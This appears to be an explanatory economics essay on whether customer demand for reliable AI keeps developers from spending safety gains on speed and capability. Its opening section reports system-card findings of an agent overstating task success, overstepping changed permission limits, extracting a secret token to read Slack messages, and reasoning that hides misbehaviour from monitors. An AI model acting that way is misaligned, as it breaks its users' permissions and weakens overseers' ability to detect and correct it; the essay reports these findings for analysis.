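# Whether commercial demand for reliability keeps AI developers from spending safety gains on speed and capability

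## Keeping a safety gain or spending it: the question and its terms

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop large AI models and sell access to them. Many customers now use these models as agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps and can act on files, email and other software. Agents sometimes delete data they should have kept, use a password without permission, or report a job as finished when it isn't. Developers pay researchers to make these failures rarer and to lower the odds of far worse outcomes, such as a model helping someone attack a power grid. When the research succeeds, the developer can sell the same product with less risk. It can also use the extra margin of safety to release sooner, build something more capable, or let the system act with less supervision. People who study the industry disagree about which of these choices paying customers encourage.

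Suppose a developer's agent works in one-hour sessions, and a person checks its work after each one. Customers start 10,000 sessions a month, and the agent takes a harmful action about once in 1,000 hours, or about ten times a month. The developer then finds a training method that halves the rate. If nothing else changes, customers suffer about five harmful actions a month. But the developer could instead advertise the agent as fit to run for two hours between checks. With the same number of sessions, customers would get 20,000 hours of work a month but still suffer about ten harmful actions, some of which would go unnoticed for longer.

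The numbers above are invented, but similar situations do occur. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its safety document, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by having each model continue the same 54,218 coding tasks in simulation. An automated monitor flagged seriously unwanted behaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. Later that month, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and follow up on work across email, text messages and Slack. On its product page, OpenAI calls Astra its most aligned model, meaning roughly the one that best does what people intend, and tells buyers they can delegate to it "with greater confidence".

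OpenAI also tested longer stretches of work. A dot did a first task, then five or ten related ones, then a last, while the limits on what it was allowed to do often changed without notice. The monitor found moderate overstepping in 8.6% of samples with five tasks in between and 19.7% with ten, so the rate more than doubled when the whole episode grew by about 70%. None of the breaches was severe. Still, if the imaginary agent behaved like this, two-hour sessions would leave customers with more than ten harmful actions a month, and the safety research would have ended in a net loss of safety.

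### Safety gains, offsetting and what remains

A *safety gain* is a new method or measure that would lower the risk of harm if the developer built and released the system as before and customers used it as before. *Offsetting*, also known as risk compensation, means using that gain to take more risk elsewhere, so that some or all of it disappears. The *kept gain* is whatever remains as lower risk once the developer has responded. Write R₀ for the risk before the new method, R₁ for the risk with the method and nothing else changed, and R₂ for the risk after the developer's response. Then

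share kept = (R₀ − R₂) / (R₀ − R₁).

In the example, R₀ is ten and R₁ is five. Two-hour sessions bring R₂ back to ten, so the share kept is zero. Ninety-minute sessions would bring R₂ to 7.5 harmful actions, and the share kept would be one half. If R₂ rises above ten, the share is negative.

Risk here means total expected harm, but a customer may well measure something else. The two-hour agent is still twice as safe as the old one per hour of work. A customer who tracks errors per job will correctly conclude that the product has improved, even though the total number of harmful actions has not changed.

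The idea became famous through cars. In 1975 the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman studied the first US federal rules requiring seat belts and other safety devices. As the economist Randall Kroszner recounts in Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*, Peltzman found that better-protected drivers drove more recklessly, so that fewer drivers died, more pedestrians and cyclists did, and total deaths stayed where they were. (Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, traces the reasoning back to Lester Lave and W. E. Weber in 1970.)

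Peltzman's estimate would mean full offsetting, but it has not held up well. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found only partial offsetting, and the engineering benefit of the devices far outweighed the effect of changes in driving. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model on richer data and found little or no offsetting. In Chicago Booth Review's interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called the study "primitive" and said he would ask a student who handed it in to redo it. He added that his critics accept the mechanism but dispute its size.

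In principle, a safety gain can also be more than fully offset, leaving total risk higher than before. This is most likely where fear was keeping people from something much more dangerous than what they were already doing. For example, a developer that has kept its most hazardous model off the market may decide that a new safeguard makes the model safe enough to sell, and selling it may add more risk than the safeguard removes from the older products.

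### What a customer means by "safe"

In Peltzman's figures, the people who ended up worse off were outside the car. AI has a similar problem, because "safe" can refer to quite different harms.

An *enterprise buyer* is a company or public body that pays for AI to use in its own work or build into its products. When such a buyer calls a system safe, it may mean that the system has few *visible failures*, which are failures frequent and traceable enough for a customer to notice and blame on the supplier. Avoiding these failures is most of what *reliability* means, which is that the system consistently does what its user needs without errors the user would notice. The buyer may also mean that the system is unlikely to ruin the buyer, for example by leaking its client records. Other people can be harmed too, such as the patients of a hospital that a criminal shuts down with the help of the same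 model. Severe harm to the buyer and severe harm to others are both forms of *tail risk*, the risk of rare and very severe harm, which ordinary use seldom reveals.

OpenAI's simulation suggests that ordinary use reveals little about how often a model seriously misbehaves. The monitor flagged minor misbehaviour, such as overstated success, in 19.46% of tasks for the old model and 13.62% for the new one, so a company running 200 tasks a month would have dozens of chances to notice it. Serious flags were much rarer. If OpenAI's rates applied to companies running 600 tasks a quarter, about 45% of those using the old model would get through the quarter without a serious incident, compared with about 69% of those using the new one. OpenAI warns that its internal traffic differs from outside use. A company with no serious incidents that quarter would have learned very little about which model it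 was using, and real catastrophes are far rarer than the incidents counted here.

The company would also have to notice the incident. In one simulated task, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra extracted a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. An action like this might not break anything, so the company could miss it.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) starts from the standard economics of product safety. Buyers who have accurate information and prefer safer products will pay less for a dangerous product or refuse it, and its maker will also lose reputation. Most buyers of complex AI systems lack this information because they can't inspect a neural network, just as they can't inspect aviation software. Where the buyer itself would bear the disaster, better information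 could correct this market failure. For example, a bank that knew a model might expose its accounts would have a strong reason to pay for a safer one.

Informing buyers does much less to encourage safety when the people harmed are strangers to them. Askell and her co-authors cite a 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians as well as the people in the cars. Those buyers shared the danger, but an AI company's customers often don't. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give the example of sexual images made without consent, which harm the person depicted. They judge the incentive to invest in safety weaker when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. A buyer may still care about outsiders, out of decency or for fear of lawsuits or bad press. But that buyer pays for a benefit that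 goes mostly to other people, and its rivals can decline to pay.

Sometimes one piece of research reduces all these harms. An agent trained to stay within its instructions, for example, will annoy its user less and is presumably less likely to do something terrible. But one harm can also become less likely as another becomes more likely. Alongside the fall in flags, OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning had become a poorer guide to its misbehaviour, which makes misconduct harder to catch. It also reported that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability on OpenAI's own scale, and it strengthened its safeguards in response. An ordinary office customer would notice that there were fewer errors, but probably none of the other changes.

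### The two views

On the optimistic view, reliability sells, so a developer that makes its systems safer gains an advantage over its rivals. Customers who trust the product stay with it and give it more important work, while a public failure can lose the developer contracts that took years to win. Spending the safety gain on a hasty release would give up that advantage. "Businesses value trust and reliability," Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Kahn (2025) in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*. The argument can hold even if customers don't care about catastrophes, provided that the work that prevents visible failures also prevents the ones customers don't see, or that somebody else can see the tail risk and put a price on it.

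The pessimistic view starts from *capability*, the range and difficulty of the tasks a system can do. Customers buy AI to get work done. Once a system is reliable enough for the job, further reducing a risk they can't observe wins no sales, but spending the same safety gain on a longer unsupervised run or a stronger model wins many. Kahn's own article reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, was winning business customers largely because it did better at tasks they cared about, especially coding. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that the most pressing threat to many AI firms is falling behind competitors, which matters far more to them than a rare, uncertain liability. Askell and her co-authors note that a company also cannot pay out more than it has, so a disaster that costs society a hundred times the company's worth threatens it with no more than bankruptcy.

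Customers can also spend some of a safety gain themselves, by supervising the system less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the use of Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let the agent act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The longest uninterrupted runs nearly doubled in about three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. These figures are limited evidence of offsetting. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users, so they had partly swapped one kind of supervision for another. Anthropic was also measuring growing familiarity rather than a reaction to a safety improvement.

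Three parties could give a developer a reason to keep a safety gain. Enterprise buyers can pay more or stay longer. Insurers can charge less to cover the damage an AI system causes, but an *exclusion*, a clause that removes a kind of loss from a policy, also removes the insurer's reason to care whether that loss becomes less likely. Regulators can fine a developer or keep a product off the market, including on behalf of people who never bought it. All three need something they can measure. The incentives may also differ between firms. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a formal model in which competition pushes the businesses that build on an AI model to invest in safety, while the model's developer may invest too little because it is not fully paid for the benefit.

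### Two senses of "counteract"

The claim that demand for reliability counteracts offsetting can mean that demand raises the level of safety a developer chooses at any given time, or that it raises the share of each new safety gain that the developer keeps. These meanings are easy to confuse, and the table shows why they differ. The figures are made up, and in every row the new method would halve the risk if nothing else changed.

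| Situation | Risk before | With the gain, nothing else changed | After the developer responds | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demand for safety | 100 | 50 | 80 | 40% |
| Demand raises the level of safety only | 60 | 30 | 48 | 40% |
| Demand raises the level and the share | 60 | 30 | 36 | 80% |
| Customers insist on 60 and reward nothing better | 60 | 30 | 60 | 0% |

In the last row, a fixed standard, whether set by a purchasing department, an insurer or a law, leaves the world safer than no demand at all (60 against 80), but it also leaves the developer free to spend every later gain in full. So proof that customers care about safety would not, by itself, show that developers keep the gains from safety research.

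Evidence on the level of safety can come from comparisons at a single time, such as whether buyers pay more for the safer of two similar models, whether they leave after an incident, and whether insurers quote lower premiums to developers with better safeguards. Evidence on the share requires following a developer from the arrival of a gain to whatever it did next, and estimating what it would have done without the gain. The Astra case shows why that estimate is difficult. The dots appendix appeared 26 days after the system card, which is consistent with OpenAI spending the gain. But OpenAI might have launched dots anyway, and it also extended its monitoring for misbehaviour to all outside use of Astra in which the model operates tools, which it says takes significant computing power. An outsider would have to know what OpenAI would have released if the count of serious flags had stayed at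 73. Written release rules that tie an agent's freedom to its measured failure rate would help, as would records of launches that a developer delayed or cancelled.

Customers' willingness to pay more for fewer visible errors does little to settle the question, because it would be expected under either view. More can be learned from measures that reduce the risk of rare, severe failures but that customers don't notice, or notice only because the product is slower or refuses more requests. If developers keep such measures where no law requires them, and don't lose business to rivals without them, that would be strong evidence for the optimistic view.

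## Theory: how a developer divides a safety gain

In 2024 the economist Philip Trammell published a small model of one AI developer deciding how far to push a dangerous technology. Offsetting occurs in the model even though the developer has no rivals, customers or regulators to consider.

Trammell writes C for capability, which covers both how powerful the system is and how widely the developer deploys it. S is the amount of safety work that people have already done. Once deployed, the system either causes a catastrophe or doesn't, and the chance that it doesn't is

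P = e^(−C/S).

C = 0 represents the most powerful system that carries no risk of catastrophe, so P is 1 there. P falls as C grows, but more safety work slows the fall. For a system with C = 1, raising S from 2 to 4 raises the probability of avoiding catastrophe from 0.61 to 0.78.

If there is no catastrophe, the developer gets C + k, where k is the value of having no (dangerous) AI at all. A catastrophe counts as zero. The developer therefore chooses C to make

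P × (C + k)

as large as possible. A small step up in capability raises C + k by a fraction 1/(C + k) for each unit of C, and it lowers P by a fraction 1/S. The developer keeps going while the first fraction is bigger and stops when they are equal, which happens at

C = S − k.

(If S is smaller than k, the developer stays at C = 0.) Putting this back into the formula for P gives P = e^(−1 + k/S).

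Suppose first that k = 0, so the developer thinks having no AI is as bad as a catastrophe. Then C = S and P is 0.37 whatever S is, so the developer spends every safety gain in full.

A positive k is more plausible, but it makes the result worse. With k = 1, raising S from 2 to 4 leads the developer to raise C from 1 to 3, and P drops from 0.61 to 0.47. If C had stayed at 1, P would have risen to 0.78. The share kept is therefore about −78%. If S had never risen above 1, this developer would have stayed at C = 0, where nothing can go wrong. Trammell compares this with flying. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would use them, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

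Trammell suggests thinking of safety work as a cut in the price of capability, where the price is the chance of survival that the developer gives up for more capability. When this price falls, the developer chooses more capability, and may choose so much more that it ends up less safe than before.

### Adding customers who pay for reliability

Nobody in Trammell's model pays for reliability, so the model alone can't show whether the optimistic or the pessimistic view is right. But customers who do pay for it are easy to add. The cases in the table are illustrations worked out from Trammell's formula, not results from a published study. Their assumptions favor the optimistic view, because customers see P itself, whereas real buyers see only some failures. In each case, k = 0 and S rises from 2 to 6.

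| What customers pay for if there is no catastrophe | C, before and after | P, before and after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability only | 2, then 6 | 0.37, then 0.37 | 0% |
| Capability, plus a fixed payment of 1 | 1, then 5 | 0.61, then 0.43 | −72% |
| Capability, but only if P is at least 0.9 | 0.21, then 0.63 | 0.90, then 0.90 | 0% |
| Capability multiplied by P⁹ | 0.2, then 0.6 | 0.90, then 0.90 | 0% |
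| C/(1 + C), which levels off | 1, then 2 | 0.61, then 0.72 | 46% |

The fixed payment represents what customers pay a developer for avoiding trouble, however capable its product is. In the algebra, it has the same effect as a larger k. It makes the developer safer at every S, but P still falls as S grows because the payment becomes smaller relative to the revenue from capability.

Letting the payment grow with capability can make things worse. If customers pay the developer with k = 1 and S = 2 an extra unit for each unit of capability, provided nothing goes wrong, P falls from 0.61 to 0.47. This happens because the extra money makes capability more attractive compared with having no AI.

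A minimum standard of P = 0.9 requires the developer to keep C at or below about 0.105 × S. The developer will raise C to that limit, so if S triples, C triples too. Under any fixed standard, the developer can use every later safety gain to raise C in this way.

Who has to meet the standard also matters. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI and a second company that adapts it for a particular use. Both earn more if the final product is safer. Suppose that without regulation the first company would bring safety up to 4 and the second would raise it to 10. (These numbers are invented, but they fit the paper's formulas if the companies split revenue in fixed proportions.) If a law requires the second company to reach at least 9, the first can save money by doing nothing and leave the second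 to reach 9 alone. The product is then less safe than it would have been without the law. In the model, suitable standards for both companies avoid this and can leave both better off.

The P⁹ row describes very fussy customers, who will pay 61% less if P drops from 1 to 0.9. They get a much safer product than customers who care only about capability, but the developer still spends every safety gain. The same is true for any other function of P, because the payoff can be written as S multiplied by something that depends only on the ratio C/S, so the best ratio is the same whatever S is.

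Only the last row has a positive kept share. In that row, a system is worth half the most customers would ever pay at C = 1, two thirds at C = 2, and three quarters at C = 3. The developer stops raising C when C × (1 + C) = S. As S goes from 2 to 6 to 12, C goes from 1 to 2 to 3, and P rises from 0.61 to 0.72 to 0.78. When S triples from 2 to 6, the developer could raise C to 3 without taking more risk than before. It stops at 2 because going from 2 to 3 would add only a twelfth of the maximum value, too little to justify the extra risk.

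### What "levelling off" has to mean

Ordinary diminishing returns are not enough to make the developer keep part of a safety gain. Suppose customers value capability at √C, so each extra unit is worth less than the last. The developer then sets C to half of S, and P is 0.61 at every S. It still spends the whole gain on capability, because quadrupling capability doubles revenue however high capability already is.

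In general, when k = 0, the developer chooses C so that C/S equals the percentage by which revenue rises when capability rises by 1%. With √C, this figure is always a half. With C/(1 + C), it is a half at C = 1, a third at C = 2 and a quarter at C = 3. The developer keeps part of a safety gain only if this figure falls as capability grows. Within this model, whether demand for reliability protects safety gains therefore depends on the demand for capability. Market data would be needed to tell whether that demand is levelling off.

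Economists who study growth find something similar for whole societies. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner decides how much risk of extinction to accept in return for faster growth. If the benefit of extra consumption shrinks quickly as consumption rises, the planner accepts very little risk, however fast the growth. If it shrinks slowly, the planner accepts much more risk, and the amount depends more on the growth rate. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes earlier models in which societies shift towards safety as they get richer, and shift further the faster the benefit of extra consumption shrinks.

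A developer may not behave like a society, in which each person can consume only a limited amount. A developer can look for new customers, so its revenue might keep growing long after its existing customers have all the capability they want.

Even when demand levels off, the first safety gains can reduce safety. In the last case in the table, with k = 1, the developer stays at C = 0 when S = 1, so P is 1. At S = 3 the product is worth launching, and P falls to 0.85. P is about the same at S = 6, then rises to 0.88 at S = 15 and 0.90 at S = 28. Trammell expects this U shape to be typical and thinks aviation followed it. Early safety work made flying common enough to kill people, and later work made each flight much safer because passengers would gain little from a recklessly flown plane.

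### How much depends on the formula for risk

All of this relies on P depending only on C/S, so that doubling the safety work lets the developer double capability at the same risk. The exact curve matters less. Trammell shows that with P = 1 − C²/S and k = 0, the developer would choose P = 2/3 instead of 0.37, still regardless of S.

The important part of the assumption is that safety work protects powerful systems as well as weak ones. Some safety work probably doesn't. A monitor that catches a clumsy agent deleting files may be useless against a cleverer agent that hides its actions. Such a monitor makes today's product safer but gives the developer little extra room to release a stronger one.

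Some risk also comes from products a developer already sells, and doesn't grow when it builds something new. Suppose this risk adds a fixed amount to the danger, so that P = e^(−(C + 1)/S). With k = 0 the developer still chooses C = S, but raising S from 2 to 4 now increases P from 0.22 to 0.29, so about a quarter of the gain remains. Trammell therefore recommends looking for measures that help most with systems the developer would release anyway.

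A developer's mistakes about its own safety also matter. If it always believes it is twice as safe as it is, it will choose a lower P, but it will still keep none of a safety gain when k = 0. Overrating each improvement is more dangerous. If doubling S halves the risk per unit of capability but the developer believes the risk falls to a quarter, it will quadruple C, and P will fall. Real developers also take time to respond, so a safety gain will usually work as intended for a while, even if they spend it later.

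The model also assumes that the developer weighs capability against actual risk. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives reasons to doubt this. Where the developer and the people worried about safety agree about the risks, Redwood expects diminishing returns to capability to lead to more spending on safety, much as in the last row of the table. But a developer under pressure from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff will try to satisfy them, and the measures that do so may not be the ones that reduce risk the most.

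### What rivals add

Competition gives a developer another reason to spend a safety gain, because customers can compare its model with competitors' models. This can undo the effect of demand leveling off.

In an extreme case, two developers compete for a market of fixed size, so customers as a whole won't pay more for better AI. Each developer's share of the market is its share of the total capability, C₁/(C₁ + C₂). Either can cause a catastrophe that ruins both, and the chance of avoiding one is P = e^(−(C₁ + C₂)/S). If they acted together, they would keep capability close to zero, since that would bring in the same money at almost no risk. Acting separately, each sets its capability to S/2, so P is 0.37 whatever S is. They use all of any safety gain to compete for each other's customers. With three developers P is 0.14, and with four it is 0.05.

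The developers would again keep part of each safety gain if customers stopped caring about small differences between two very capable models. So when developers compete, customers must both feel that they have plenty of capability and stop switching to whichever developer offers slightly more.

Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and their co-authors have studied races like this in detail, and they call the choice developers face the safety-performance tradeoff. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive version of one of their models, built by the group Modeling Cooperation. The group describes a scenario in which a breakthrough lets everyone make their AI safer with little sacrifice. A few years later, the systems on the market are just as risky as before, because each company has used the breakthrough to build something riskier and keep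 up with its rivals.

This doesn't always happen in the model. Companies may already be at a "performance boundary", where further performance is prohibitively expensive. They then have nothing to spend a safety gain on, so any safety improvement lowers the risk. This means safety research can do the most good when companies care least about safety, because those companies will have gone all the way to the boundary. Companies that have stayed a little short of the boundary may respond to a small safety improvement by moving closer to it. Modeling Cooperation adds that a safety improvement might also help researchers push the boundary outwards, in which case companies would spend some of the improvement on performance.

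Modeling Cooperation and Trammell disagree about how often safety work backfires altogether. Trammell thinks people should sometimes expect it. Modeling Cooperation calls it highly unlikely in practice, because backfiring in its model requires a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a contest with a particular mathematical form. The first condition is close to Trammell's assumption about C/S, so how often safety work backfires probably depends a good deal on whether new safety methods still work on much stronger systems.

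These models also allow for the optimistic view. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let each developer divide its computing power between performance and safety. A number θ sets how much harder it is to make a system safe as its performance rises. They note that θ may be low, or even negative, when buyers consider a system good only if it is safe. Their example is self-driving cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless they are both capable and safe. In that case a developer has little to gain from neglecting safety.

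But in a footnote, they distinguish performance that comes from investment from performance that comes from how a company decides to use the product. A carmaker can limit the same self-driving mode to motorways or also allow it on city streets, and they expect allowing it on city streets to reduce safety. Letting an agent run for two hours between checks instead of one looks like the same sort of decision. Customers who insist on a well-made agent may still want to give it more freedom than is safe.

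The effect of cheaper computing power also depends on θ. If safety and performance both grow with the square root of the computing power used for them, cheaper computing makes the world safer when θ is below 1 and more dangerous when it is above 1. Jensen and his co-authors also find that one developer with a large enough cost advantage will become extremely safe, because its rivals can't keep up and it can stop racing, but that a small advantage can make things worse.

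### More developers, and when they hold back

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above human level across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to end in disaster but slows the firm down. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more into speed, and the risk of disaster rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a disaster would hurt them whether or not they took part.

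There are exceptions. The University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) explains that when a market has few firms, giving each of them more resources can make the outcome safer, because they can then spend on both speed and safety. A safety method that needs less staff time and computing power also frees up resources, so developers in such a market might put some of the saving back into safety. A firm that can convincingly commit to moving slowly should also lead its competitors to slow down. Even adding a competitor can make the outcome safer if it is a cautious public project.

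Gan (2026) is less hopeful about restraint by one company. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three developers during a "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to outperforming human scientists in every field. The takeoff lasts 18 months if the developers race and 69 months if they all follow a common limit on research. If only one developer adopts the limit, its rivals slow down, but by less than the limit would require. Raising the share of computing power that every developer spends on safety from 5% to 25% cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, while the common limit cuts it to 4%.

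These numbers aren't forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario and then set the strength of competition so that developers would race at that speed. Gan also leaves customer revenue out of what the developers try to maximise, so the model can't show whether demand for reliability would slow them down.

The kind of safety gain can matter too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research advances at a steady speed. If either firm gets ahead of the safety research, both are in danger. In the simplest version, the danger is the same however far ahead they get. For one set of values for the profits from being ahead, racing and holding back are both stable outcomes when the danger is 0.7 a year and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. If a measure cuts the danger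 to 0.4, racing is the only one of the two that remains stable. If the danger stays at 0.7 but safety research speeds up to 0.8 of the firms' top speed, only holding back does.

A safety gain encourages racing if it makes recklessness less deadly, and patience if it lets safety research keep up. But however fast safety research moves, racing remains a stable outcome if the danger starts at zero and grows only gently as the firms pull ahead.

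Release dates follow a similar pattern. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that can release a possibly unsafe product now or test it first. When the product is very likely to be unsafe, neither releases early. When the risk is lower, both may rush to release, even though their combined profit would be higher if they waited. A safety gain can therefore trigger early releases that the higher risk had prevented. At intermediate risk, competition can instead delay release. If private testing reveals little, each firm may wait for the other to release first and learn from what happens.

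One experiment gives some reason to doubt that people respond to risk as closely as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe and unsafe development in races that differed in how large the risk could get. Their choices depended more on their position in the race than on the level of risk. If developers behave like this, lowering the risk won't by itself make them more reckless, so they will keep more of a safety gain than the models predict. But they will give up safety when they fall behind, whatever the risk. The players were not running AI companies, so this is only weak evidence about developers.

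### Developers who aren't holding back

Trammell doesn't claim that offsetting is a large problem for AI. When one reader objected that AI developers were already going about as fast as they could, so safety work couldn't speed them up, Trammell largely agreed. Offsetting is strong only when worries about safety hold a developer well below the capability it would otherwise choose, and in 2024 Trammell didn't think they were holding AI developers back that much.

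The model shows this if capability has an upper limit. Let k = 1 and let 3 be the highest capability that a developer can reach, or would want to. At S = 4, the developer is already at this limit and P is 0.47. Doubling S to 8 raises P to 0.69, and the developer keeps the entire gain because it can't raise capability further, or doesn't want to. This is the performance boundary described earlier, reached here by a developer with no rivals.

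Trammell also thought this had a good chance of changing. Once developers can build systems with enormous potential benefits but serious risks, they may hold back a lot, and a safety gain could then let them release a lot more capability. There are signs that this has begun, such as the stronger safeguards OpenAI added for Astra. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Amodei called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of several rival companies agreed. But it is much easier to call for a slowdown than to carry one out. Later that month, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which, as Gan points out, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

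If Trammell is right, offsetting will vary among a developer's products. It should be weakest for ordinary office tools, which the developer already makes as capable as it can, and strongest for models that the developer has finished but thinks are too dangerous to release.

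## Theory: what buyers pay for when they see only some failures

A developer can earn more from safer AI even if it bears none of the direct costs of accidents. In a model of the AI supply chain, Tsoy assumes that the businesses that build on the AI bear all of these costs, so they will pay more for AI that causes fewer accidents. This is the strongest formal case so far for the optimistic view, and it holds even if everyone involved cares only about profit.

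Tsoy's example is competing travel agencies whose chatbots all run on the same AI model. If a chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, but the company that supplied the model (the provider) bears none of the loss. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each agency separately. Each agency decides how much safety training to add, and then they compete for travellers. An agency that expects fewer accidents gains more from using the AI, and the provider gets part of that gain through the fee.

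### How much safety the customers want

Safety training here means collecting examples of good and bad answers and training the model on them. Tsoy writes an agency's cost for each unit it sells as

a + b/n^β.

The number of useful examples behind the agency's chatbot is n, whether the provider or the agency collected them. The constant a is the cost that would remain with perfect training. The coefficient b is the extra cost of accidents when n = 1, and it rises if regulators raise fines or travellers become less forgiving. The exponent β measures how quickly training reduces accidents. Halving the accidents takes twice as many examples if β = 1 and four times as many if β = 0.5. Tsoy takes this shape from "scaling laws", which describe how the errors of AI systems fall in a regular way as their training data grows.

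Each example costs the agency λ. Write A for the profit that the agency loses when its cost per unit goes up by one. The agency then wants to make

A × b/n^β + λn

as small as possible. It keeps adding examples until the next one would cost more than it saves, which happens when the total reaches

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

If β = 1, this is the square root of bA/λ. Suppose an agency wants 100,000 examples. If the penalty for accidents rises fourfold, the agency will want 200,000, and accidents will halve. So far, this is consistent with the optimistic view.

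But the agency doesn't care who supplies the examples. Say the provider's training is worth 40 examples to the agency, which adds 60 of its own. If the provider does more training and raises that to 70, the agency adds only 30. The total is still 100, so the chatbot causes as many accidents as before, even though the provider kept its safety gain. The agency saves the cost of collecting 30 examples, and the provider can ask for part of that saving in its fee. So as long as customers still do safety work of their own, a safer model sells because it saves them effort, and it doesn't make travellers any safer.

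If the accident penalty rises fourfold, the agency wants 200 examples, but the provider still supplies 40 and the agency collects the other 160. An example from the provider is worth only what the agency would have spent to collect one itself, and a higher penalty doesn't change that cost. A law requiring the provider to supply 70 instead of 40 wouldn't change the total, because the agency would collect 30 fewer.

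A provider can raise the total only by supplying more than its customers want, at which point the customers add nothing themselves. Tsoy finds that this can happen when the provider has many customers, because one improvement serves all of them. This case may describe the large AI developers better, since most offices that use a chatbot presumably never train it. But those offices can cut back on other precautions, such as having someone read the answers before they go out.

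A developer can also find a better training method, such as one that makes every example count double. With β = 1, accidents would halve if everyone collected as many examples as before. But the agency now needs fewer examples, and under the formula it cuts the total from 100 to about 71. Those 71 are as effective as 141 old ones, so accidents fall by 29% instead of 50%, and the share kept is about 59%. That is higher than in most of the cases worked out from Trammell's model, largely because Tsoy's agencies can only turn a safety gain into money, and nobody in the model can use it to release sooner or to let the chatbot do more on its own.

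### Why the provider may do too little

Suppose a provider has ten customers and could make an improvement that saves each of them 10. If the two sides bargain as equals, the provider will collect about half of the savings, or 50, so it won't make the improvement if doing so costs 60, even though the customers would save 100 in total. The customers would all be better off if they shared the cost, but each one negotiates alone, and only after the provider has decided what to spend. Tsoy finds that the provider invests more if it charges a subscription than if it charges for each piece of text the model processes.

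Competition pushes the customers the other way. A travel agency with fewer accidents takes business from the others, so it invests more in safety than would suit the agencies as a group. (Competition also cuts their profits, which can leave them with less reason to invest at all.)

Tsoy's main results are for a single provider, but an appendix considers several. Competition between them would lower fees but leave investment in safety unchanged, whereas in the race models developers use up their safety gains competing with each other. Tsoy's result requires that customers find it hard to switch. If switching were easy, providers would undercut each other until none made any money from the service.

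Tsoy states that the model covers everyday errors that more data steadily reduces and leaves out catastrophic risk. Tsoy also assumes that extra safety training never makes the AI less useful, because each customer has already chosen a balance between caution and usefulness and the extra data helps the AI match that balance. This assumption removes most of the conflict between safety and usefulness that worries pessimists. A safeguard that slows the product down or blocks legitimate requests would need a different model.

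Another assumption may matter even more. Tsoy's customers know how much safety training the provider has done when they negotiate the fee.

### Quality that the buyer can't see

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) drops that assumption. In its model, a professional such as a doctor or an engineer buys an AI system and can pay to double-check its advice. The developer can spend money to make the system more accurate, but the buyer can't see whether it has. If the law makes the buyer pay for any harm to others, the developer spends nothing, and accuracy stays at the level outside research has made freely available.

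If the buyer paid extra for an accurate system, the developer would get the same price whether or not it had done the work to make the system accurate, so it would skip that work. The buyer expects this and refuses to pay extra. As in Tsoy's model, accidents cost the developer nothing, but here the developer invests nothing in safety.

Making the developer liable gives it a reason to invest, but can also lead users to check less. De Chiara and colleagues find that progress in the underlying technology can backfire too, because users may stop checking while checking is still worthwhile. Customers would then offset a safety gain, as in Tsoy's model, but by supervising less.

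The classic account of hidden quality is the economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, "The Market for 'Lemons'". In an AI version with invented numbers, half the models on sale are careful ones, worth 10 to a buyer and costing 8 to supply, and half are careless ones, worth 4 and costing 3. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most 7, the average value. Careful developers can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave the market. Buyers then realise that only careless models remain and pay no more than 4. Careful models go unsold, even though a sale at 9 would leave both buyer and developer better off.

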